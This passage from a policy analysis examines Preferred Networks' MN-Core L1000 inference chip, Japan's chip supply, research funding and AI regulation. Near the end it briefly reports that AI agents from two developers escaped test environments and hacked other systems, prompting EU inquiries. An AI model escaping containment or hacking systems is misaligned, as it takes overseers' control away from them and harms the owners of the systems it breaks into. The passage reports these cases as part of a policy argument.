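The L1000 is a chip for inference, where memory is often the bottleneck. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 70 gigabytes. A chip that reads 24 terabytes a second can therefore produce at most about 340 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is. Okanohara wrote in his March 2024 slides that, without special measures, inference uses only a few percent of a chip's capacity, while training uses up to 40%.

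Providers get round this by answering many requests at once, so the chip reads the parameters only once for the whole batch. In a study of possible successors to Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, Makino (2024) explained that this works less well with long texts. With *B* short requests in a batch, the chip has to read only about 1/(2*B*) bytes per operation. But it also has to read a separate stored record of the text in each request. As the texts get longer, these records make up most of the data it reads, and the amount rises to about one byte per operation whatever the size of the batch. The chip then has to read data faster, which requires more memory bandwidth.

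Chip designers provide it in different ways. Nvidia, AMD and Google use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of ordinary memory (DRAM) beside the processor. Groq and Cerebras rely on SRAM, which sits on the processor itself and is much faster, but takes up so much space that it holds far less. PFN plans to stack DRAM directly on top of the L1000's logic, which it expects will provide several times the bandwidth of HBM and enough capacity for large models.

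Placing memory directly above each arithmetic unit saves energy because the signal travels less than a millimetre. Makino estimated that reading a DRAM cell takes about 10 femtojoules, while sending the signal through a centimetre of wiring takes at least a hundred times as much. He argued that GPUs would gain much less from stacking, because their units share a common memory and data would still have to cross the chip, whereas MN-Core's units already have their own memory. For a chip to be released in 2028, he forecast memory bandwidth of more than 100 terabytes a second from an MN-Core design, 24 from Nvidia and 12.8 from AMD. Kobe University is a partner in MN-Core's development, so it is not a neutral source.

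Heat is the obvious danger in stacking, because DRAM tolerates it badly. Okanohara said stacking is possible only with logic as efficient as PFN's. Makino was less worried, because bonding the layers directly removes a resin that traps heat in today's HBM.

In April 2026 Okanohara said the L1000 was meant to deliver ten times a GPU's performance for the same cost. PFN's product page instead lists up to ten times the speed. Neither comparison specifies the GPU, and both figures are still targets because PFN has shown only a mock-up of the chip. In *3rd Grand Canvas*, a PFN presentation from November 2024, Fukuda gave 2026 as the launch year, but PFN now gives 2027. If GPUs improve fourfold every three years, a year's delay cuts a tenfold lead to about sixfold.

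Other companies are stacking memory on logic. The Taiwanese designer PieceMakers plans to ship stacked DRAM for AI in 2027, according to Downing (2026) in *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM*. A Chinese company, DFSX, is working on similar technology, as Mujtaba (2026) reported in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*. Makino warned in 2024 that China might take the lead within several years, because limits on its imports of HBM and chipmaking machines gave it a strong reason to develop stacking.

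### Does a Japanese design reduce dependence?

TSMC of Taiwan manufactured both existing MN-Core chips. PFN has been developing another very efficient accelerator under contract to NEDO since 2024, and Okanohara's roadmap shows it being made on Samsung's 2-nanometre process in South Korea. SEMIFIVE (2026), a Korean company that develops custom chips for other firms, announced in November 2026 that it would work with PFN on the MN-Core L2000 series, the next inference chips.

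With these chips, Japan would no longer depend on Nvidia's prices or its decisions about whom to supply first, but it would still rely on foreign factories. The foundries themselves use American design software and equipment, which gives the US government influence over them too. Samsung's 4-nanometre line in Pyeongtaek was fully booked in September 2026, according to *SEMIFIVE begins HyperAccel chip production on Samsung 4nm as capacity tightens* (Wang, 2026). In a shortage, PFN would have to compete for production with much larger customers.

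MN-Core chips are therefore most useful as a second source of accelerators. A country that can use two kinds is less exposed to problems with either, as long as its software runs on both. MN-Core does not offer the same security as a downloaded open-weight model, because a data centre needs a continuing supply of new and replacement chips.

Production in Japan would change this. Under their basic agreement, PFN, Rapidus and Sakura Internet could design, make and run the chips in Japan. But the agreement is a statement of intent, and Okanohara's April 2026 roadmap assigns no MN-Core chip to Rapidus. Until Rapidus takes an order for a particular chip, the agreement does little to secure Japan's chip supply.

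### The supercomputer that chose GPUs

FugakuNEXT, the successor to Fugaku, could have given MN-Core a large domestic customer. Makino's team had studied a design for it based on MN-Core with stacked memory. In March 2026 the research institute RIKEN described the machine as combining the world's most advanced GPU technology with a Japanese CPU. Nvidia is designing the GPU part.

The team's own tests suggest one reason to be cautious about MN-Core. In a type of simulation common in astronomy, the core calculation reached 65% of the chip's peak speed for that type of arithmetic, but the whole program reached only 4%. The researchers attributed this to a slow host processor and to the need to set the number of times a step repeats before the run starts. They thought they could fix both problems and reach about 40%. MN-Core 2 did better in a simulation of electromagnetic fields, running about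 a third faster than Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

RIKEN also wanted a machine that follows world standards and international partnerships, and explicitly rejected a "Galapagos" approach, the Japanese term for technology that develops in isolation and sells only at home. Existing GPU software runs on such a machine with few changes. Makino complained that Japan holds back progress in chip design by choosing established architectures for its national supercomputers. RIKEN put compatibility first even though its public project had an interest in Japanese hardware, but this doesn't prove that MN-Core is the worse technology.

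### Paying for volume production

PFN had about 450 employees in July 2026, according to Preferred Networks' *Company Factsheet* (2026). Its investors include Shin-Etsu Chemical, which makes silicon wafers, and the venture arm of Tokyo Electron, which makes chipmaking equipment. These are useful partners for a chip designer, but PFN will need more capital to produce chips in volume.

Okanohara has acknowledged this. He told CNBC in 2025 that PFN would need "huge funds" when it brought products such as semiconductors to the world market, and that it would aim to list on the stock market then, in about three to five years. That would be 2028 to 2030, whereas the L1000 is due in 2027. Hsiao reported that PFN was already preparing a listing by September 2026.

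In May 2026, the American AI chipmaker Cerebras planned to raise $4.7 billion in its share offering, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems ups shares, raises range to $150 to $160* (2026). Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' planned 10 billion yen investment in PFN is worth about $67 million at the exchange rate Okanohara used in his lecture, or a seventieth as much. The investment is also tied to the two companies' joint development, so PFN isn't free to spend it all on making chips.

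The state is funding research on later chips. Under its NEDO project with Tenstorrent, Preferred Networks will spend five years developing AI chiplets (small chips that manufacturers combine in one package) with stacked memory. Tenstorrent will develop the central processors, and the two companies will jointly develop optical links between the parts. They plan to commercialise the results after the project ends, in 2031 or later. The project therefore won't pay for volume production of the L1000, and Preferred Networks will have to raise that money from investors or from customers who order the chip in advance.

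## What he asks of the state: research access, people, data and rules

Okanohara also wants the state to improve the conditions for research. His two talks to the education ministry (MEXT) in 2024 ended with four requests: give researchers the latest computing power and AI models, promote AI for science, make chip research attractive, and get more people to move between companies and universities. A vice-minister, the president of RIKEN and an executive of Rapidus attended the February talk, according to MEXT's *次世代半導体のアカデミアにおける研究開発等に関する検討会（第２回）議事次第* (2024).

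### Computing power and models for researchers

Okanohara argued that researchers in every field need the latest computing power and models to stay competitive. Because large models are hard to design, build and maintain, he also proposed support teams that combine people who know a scientific field with people who can design and use AI models. He offered PFN's help. A ministry would need to compare that offer with others.

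He showed both panels what such support could look like. A user told a language model in Japanese to replace one atom in a chemical reaction with iron, cobalt and platinum in turn, and to plot the activation energy, the barrier the reaction must cross. The model wrote the program, a simulator ran it, and iron looked promising. The user still had to know which atom was worth replacing, but didn't need to write code.

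Okanohara uses "AI for science" to mean applying AI to the open problems of each field. PFN's example is Matlantis, which simulates materials. The usual method, density functional theory, is slow because it calculates a material's energy from the behaviour of its electrons. PFN ran a large number of these calculations and trained a neural network to predict their results. In May 2024 Okanohara said that the network was as accurate as the original method and 20 million times faster, and that nearly 80 organisations used it. By his April 2026 lecture, more than 150 did. The speedup depends on the comparison, since a single 2026 slide gives it as 20 million times in Japanese and "over 10,000 times" in English. Either way, PFN does the slow calculations once and many researchers benefit, which is a good argument for shared facilities.

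He did not think every research group needs a huge model. He listed research topics such as alternatives to the Transformer (the design behind most language models), better memory and theoretical guarantees of safety, and noted that models of a given size were quickly becoming more capable. A theorist can test many of these ideas on a small model, but a biologist who wants to apply AI needs the best model available. He therefore has a stronger case for giving scientists access to existing models than for helping every university train its own.

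In May 2024 Okanohara thought it more realistic for AI to support researchers than to do research itself, which turned out to be too cautious. Two years later he showed the finance ministry AutoResearch, a program in which one language model runs experiments to improve the training of another while people sleep. If AI can run experiments by itself, researchers without access to good models and computing power will fall behind faster.

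The education ministry adopted a basic strategy for AI for science in March 2026 and opened an AI office in April, according to the Cabinet Office's *総合科学技術・イノベーション会議有識者議員懇談会 議事概要* (2026). This is broadly what he had asked for, though the ministry had many other advisers.

### People and chip research

Okanohara complained that people who move between companies and research often go only one way. He wanted universities to take on questions that companies can't spend long on, and companies to use what universities learn. He expected this to take patient work.

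Okanohara gave no reason on his slides for making chip research attractive, but the panel gave several. MEXT's *これまでの議論を踏まえ今後重点的に取り組むべき技術課題等（中間整理案）* (2024) records its opinions, including that Japan lagged behind the United States and China in circuit design and that state support for industry and for universities was out of balance. The panel also wanted more exchange of staff, and larger research budgets to attract good researchers and students. Okanohara had asked the ministry only to convey the appeal of the subject, but the money probably matters more. Publicity also won't fix another problem the panel noted, a shortage of places where academics can design, build and test chips.

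### Shared data

Speaking to language researchers in March 2024, Okanohara called on companies and universities to build datasets together and share their findings and problems. He said Japan lacked both good open Japanese text and data for particular uses. A company adapting a language model to its own work has internal documents to train it on, but there was no standard data for training or testing such systems. Without a common test, a buyer can't easily compare two suppliers' products. He also asked whether developers could use textbooks and other books, which he believed commercial developers already used heavily.

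Japanese companies are unusually reluctant to share data. Tanabe (2026) reports in *人工知能基本計画が目指す信頼できる AI* that 75% of them neither exchanged data with other companies nor provided any in a survey for fiscal 2024, compared with 20 to 27% in the United States and Germany. Tanabe found good data and usable systems in medicine and academic research, but doubted that industry as a whole had them. That is a problem for a strategy that relies on data from Japan's factories. Companies also have a commercial reason not to share, because data that improves a shared model would help their competitors too.

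GENIAC has begun to fund some of this work. In *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ*, Tsuruoka (2025), an economy ministry official, lists a PFN project on 3D city and building data among GENIAC's data projects.

### Nine exams in three years

Okanohara's May 2024 talk also set two checkable targets. He said AI could realistically pass nine professional licensing exams within three years: those for doctors, lawyers, judicial scriveners (who handle property registration and court papers), patent attorneys, certified public accountants, tax accountants, labour and social security consultants, administrative scriveners (who prepare official applications) and pharmacists. He wanted research that would enable AI to support half the work in these professions within ten years.

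The deadline for the exams is May 2027. In April 2026 Okanohara reported that AI had reached the pass level in the exams for doctors and accountants, citing a blog post by LifePrompt. He gave no results for the other seven. AI will probably meet this target, because developers now train models on problems with checkable answers, like those in exams, and reward them for correct ones. Okanohara said in the same lecture that AI could now do anything whose final result can be measured.

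Professional work is harder to measure. He warned in 2024 of a large gap between passing an exam and being useful in practice, and said that models lacked reasoning, expert knowledge, common sense and a suitable way of working with people. He wanted AI to take over particular tasks and leave the jobs to people.

His ten-year target is also ambiguous. He spoke of AI supporting half of the work, and of professionals finishing their present work with half the effort. If AI supports half of a tax accountant's work and halves the time that part takes, the accountant saves only a quarter of the total time. The accountant would save half only if AI's share took no human time, even for checking.

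In *AIの法制度について* (2024), Preferred Networks said that its terms for PLaMo prohibited customers from using the output for important decisions about people or companies in fields such as medicine, law and employment. Such terms would apply even to a PLaMo model that had passed the bar exam.

The best evidence in his slides that AI can do professional work comes from programming, which is not among the nine professions. In April 2026 he put the cost of AI's help with software at about $8 an hour and said many engineers were starting to want it permanently at that price. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but a client may not learn for years whether legal advice was sound. He proposed no way to measure progress in the nine professions, and the second target runs to 2034, so it is too early to judge that target.

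### The government as first customer

On 20 February 2026 PFN presented a broader set of requests to the communications ministry. The slides, Preferred Networks' *AI時代における新しいインフラ投資への期待* (2026), name no speaker, so the requests are the company's, not specifically Okanohara's.

PFN wanted the government to be a "launch customer" that uses new technology early, through systems such as the Government Cloud, to encourage private investment. It also asked the state to invest alongside industry in technology that combines optics and electronics, a field where PFN has its own project.

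The company called data and evaluation the most important part of developing and using AI. It asked for Japanese sources that represent the country's culture correctly and for a trustworthy way to test models. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, also need good sources because they look up information while they work. Present systems check the identity of people and devices, so PFN also wanted ways to delegate authority to agents and audit what they do.

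Beyond specialist training, PFN wanted education to produce an "AI-native generation" that uses AI correctly as a matter of course, and it wanted people of all ages to have safe access to AI. The government has a similar aim. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (July 2026) calls for more and better-skilled people to put AI into practice, and for data to build up as workplaces use AI.

PFN also hoped for shared data and education across the Asia-Pacific region. It reasoned that data and talent are proportional to population, and the region has 4.7 billion of the world's 8.1 billion people. This reasoning is weak, because the United States leads in AI with about 4% of the world's people. A regional market could still help PFN, which is developing a model for finance in Cambodia.

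The government has gone part of the way towards becoming a launch customer. It is piloting its Gennai system for 180,000 employees and planned to use it to test PLaMo 2.0 Prime and models from NTT Data and Fujitsu on Sakura Internet's cloud, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. From September to November 2026, officials were to compare answers from these models and from others already in Gennai without knowing which model had written them. The agency said it wanted to create steady demand for domestic AI and would use the results to decide how to buy models from the next fiscal year, but it did not commit to buying any of those tested.

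Blind comparisons would be better evidence about PLaMo than PFN's own benchmarks. But they measure which answer officials prefer, and officials can prefer a wrong answer because it is better written. The trial also covers an older generation of PLaMo than the one used for PFN's October translation model.

### Guidelines, a law and a plan

Japan governs AI mainly through soft law, meaning official guidance that companies follow voluntarily. The communications and economy ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024, merging three earlier sets of guidance (総務省・経済産業省's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024)). Under the guidelines, companies should match their precautions to the size and likelihood of the risk, as the economy ministry's Nagano (2025) explains in *AIガバナンス関連施策の最新動向*.

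Parliament passed an AI law on 28 May 2025. It sets up a government strategy headquarters and provides for guidelines, analysis of cases where AI has infringed people's rights, and guidance to businesses. It adds no new regulations or penalties, according to CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*. In December 2025 the cabinet adopted a basic plan with four policies: faster use of AI, stronger development, leadership in AI governance, and continuing change in society. Tanabe noted that the plan is built around "trustworthy AI" but never strictly defines the term.

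Okanohara has helped to oversee the guidelines, but he has not publicly argued for or against binding law in any known talk or interview. Gakusei Shinbun did not ask him about regulation. He attended the joint meeting of 14 March 2024 on the guidelines' final draft, but he is not among the speakers identified in the minutes (総務省's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第27回）・AIガバナンス検討会（第23回）・AI事業者ガイドライン検討会（第3回）合同会議 議事概要* (2024)). His seat on the committee is weak evidence of his views, because other members who supported soft law also thought that some conduct might eventually need binding rules.

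### The risks he named

In April 2026 Okanohara said the risks of AI had become real in the previous year. He listed complaints about the data Nvidia and Anthropic had used for training, AI companies' access to users' conversations, the use of generative AI in defence, the danger of letting agents make decisions in war (his example was the war in Iran), and bias in foreign models.

Later in the lecture he advised organisations on working with AI. He said people should set the goals and limits, and divide large jobs into tasks so that they can choose which to give to AI. They should also control what data an agent can see and what it may do, because it treats confidential and public information alike. He called OpenClaw, a popular agent, convenient but very dangerous. He also said people should check an agent's work continuously and be able to step in.

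This is sensible advice for a company that uses agents. Members of the guidelines committee made similar suggestions in February 2026, such as isolating agents from other systems and giving them as few permissions as possible. METI's *第八回 ＡＩ事業者ガイドライン検討会 議事要旨* (2026) omits the speakers' names, so the suggestions may or may not have been his.

Continuous checking conflicts with one of the main attractions of agents, which is that they can work unattended. The AutoResearch instructions on his slide tell the model not to ask whether it should continue, because the human may be asleep. His remedies also cover only some of the risks he lists. A customer can keep secrets from an agent, but can't find out what data a developer used for training or make a foreign supplier correct a bias.

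### The case for binding rules

Preferred Networks (PFN) has taken a position on legislation, though Okanohara has not. On 10 September 2024, the company told a government study group that guidelines and existing laws were the right approach, and that it was hasty to legislate so soon after the guidelines came out. It argued that laws against defamation and against obstructing a business by deception already covered typical abuses, and that Japan should not start with strict rules and relax them later, because by then its developers would have lost the race.

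The speaker was Shuhei Fujimura, an assistant to PFN's chief executive, according to 内閣府's *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). He said that the state should legislate only where market pressure fails, and that start-ups could not handle heavy reporting duties. When asked how PFN could reconcile innovation with favouring domestic models, he suggested limited preferences in government procurement, which would help PFN sell to the state.

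Preferred Networks had been sceptical of broad debates about AI for years. In *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), the company asked the government to specify which kind of AI it meant and to discuss concrete risks instead of scenarios from fiction. The company regarded AI that could creatively solve unfamiliar problems as hypothetical, with no visible technical path to it. That view is out of date, and Okanohara said in 2026 that AI was already smarter than people in many areas.

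Voluntary rules work best on companies that already intend to behave well. One participant in the March 2024 meeting pointed out that even a company with high-risk AI can ignore the guidelines. CSIS says the guidelines often fail to reach small businesses and that malicious users won't follow them. Some members of the study group that heard Fujimura wanted binding law for the most important matters, and one suggested requiring developers to disclose information so that users could judge the risks.

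The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer of such a model to test it and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

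PFN objected to any rule based on a model's size, arguing that data quality matters more and that regulators should look at how people use a model. Okanohara's later slides support the first point. If better data can replace several tens of times as much computing power, a dangerous model could stay below a threshold based on computing power. But PFN's fear that such rules would hold back Japanese developers looks exaggerated for its own models, because training PLaMo-13B took only about a ninetieth of the EU's threshold number of operations.

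The argument about use has weakened since 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, according to Reuters. No customer had misused those agents, so a law that covered only customers' use would not have applied. The EU's law may not apply either, because some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported.

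PFN's most practical objection was that Japan could not enforce its rules against foreign developers. The EU can threaten to shut a developer out of a very large market. Japan could make the same threat, but its market is smaller, and its companies would lose access to models that no domestic developer can yet replace.
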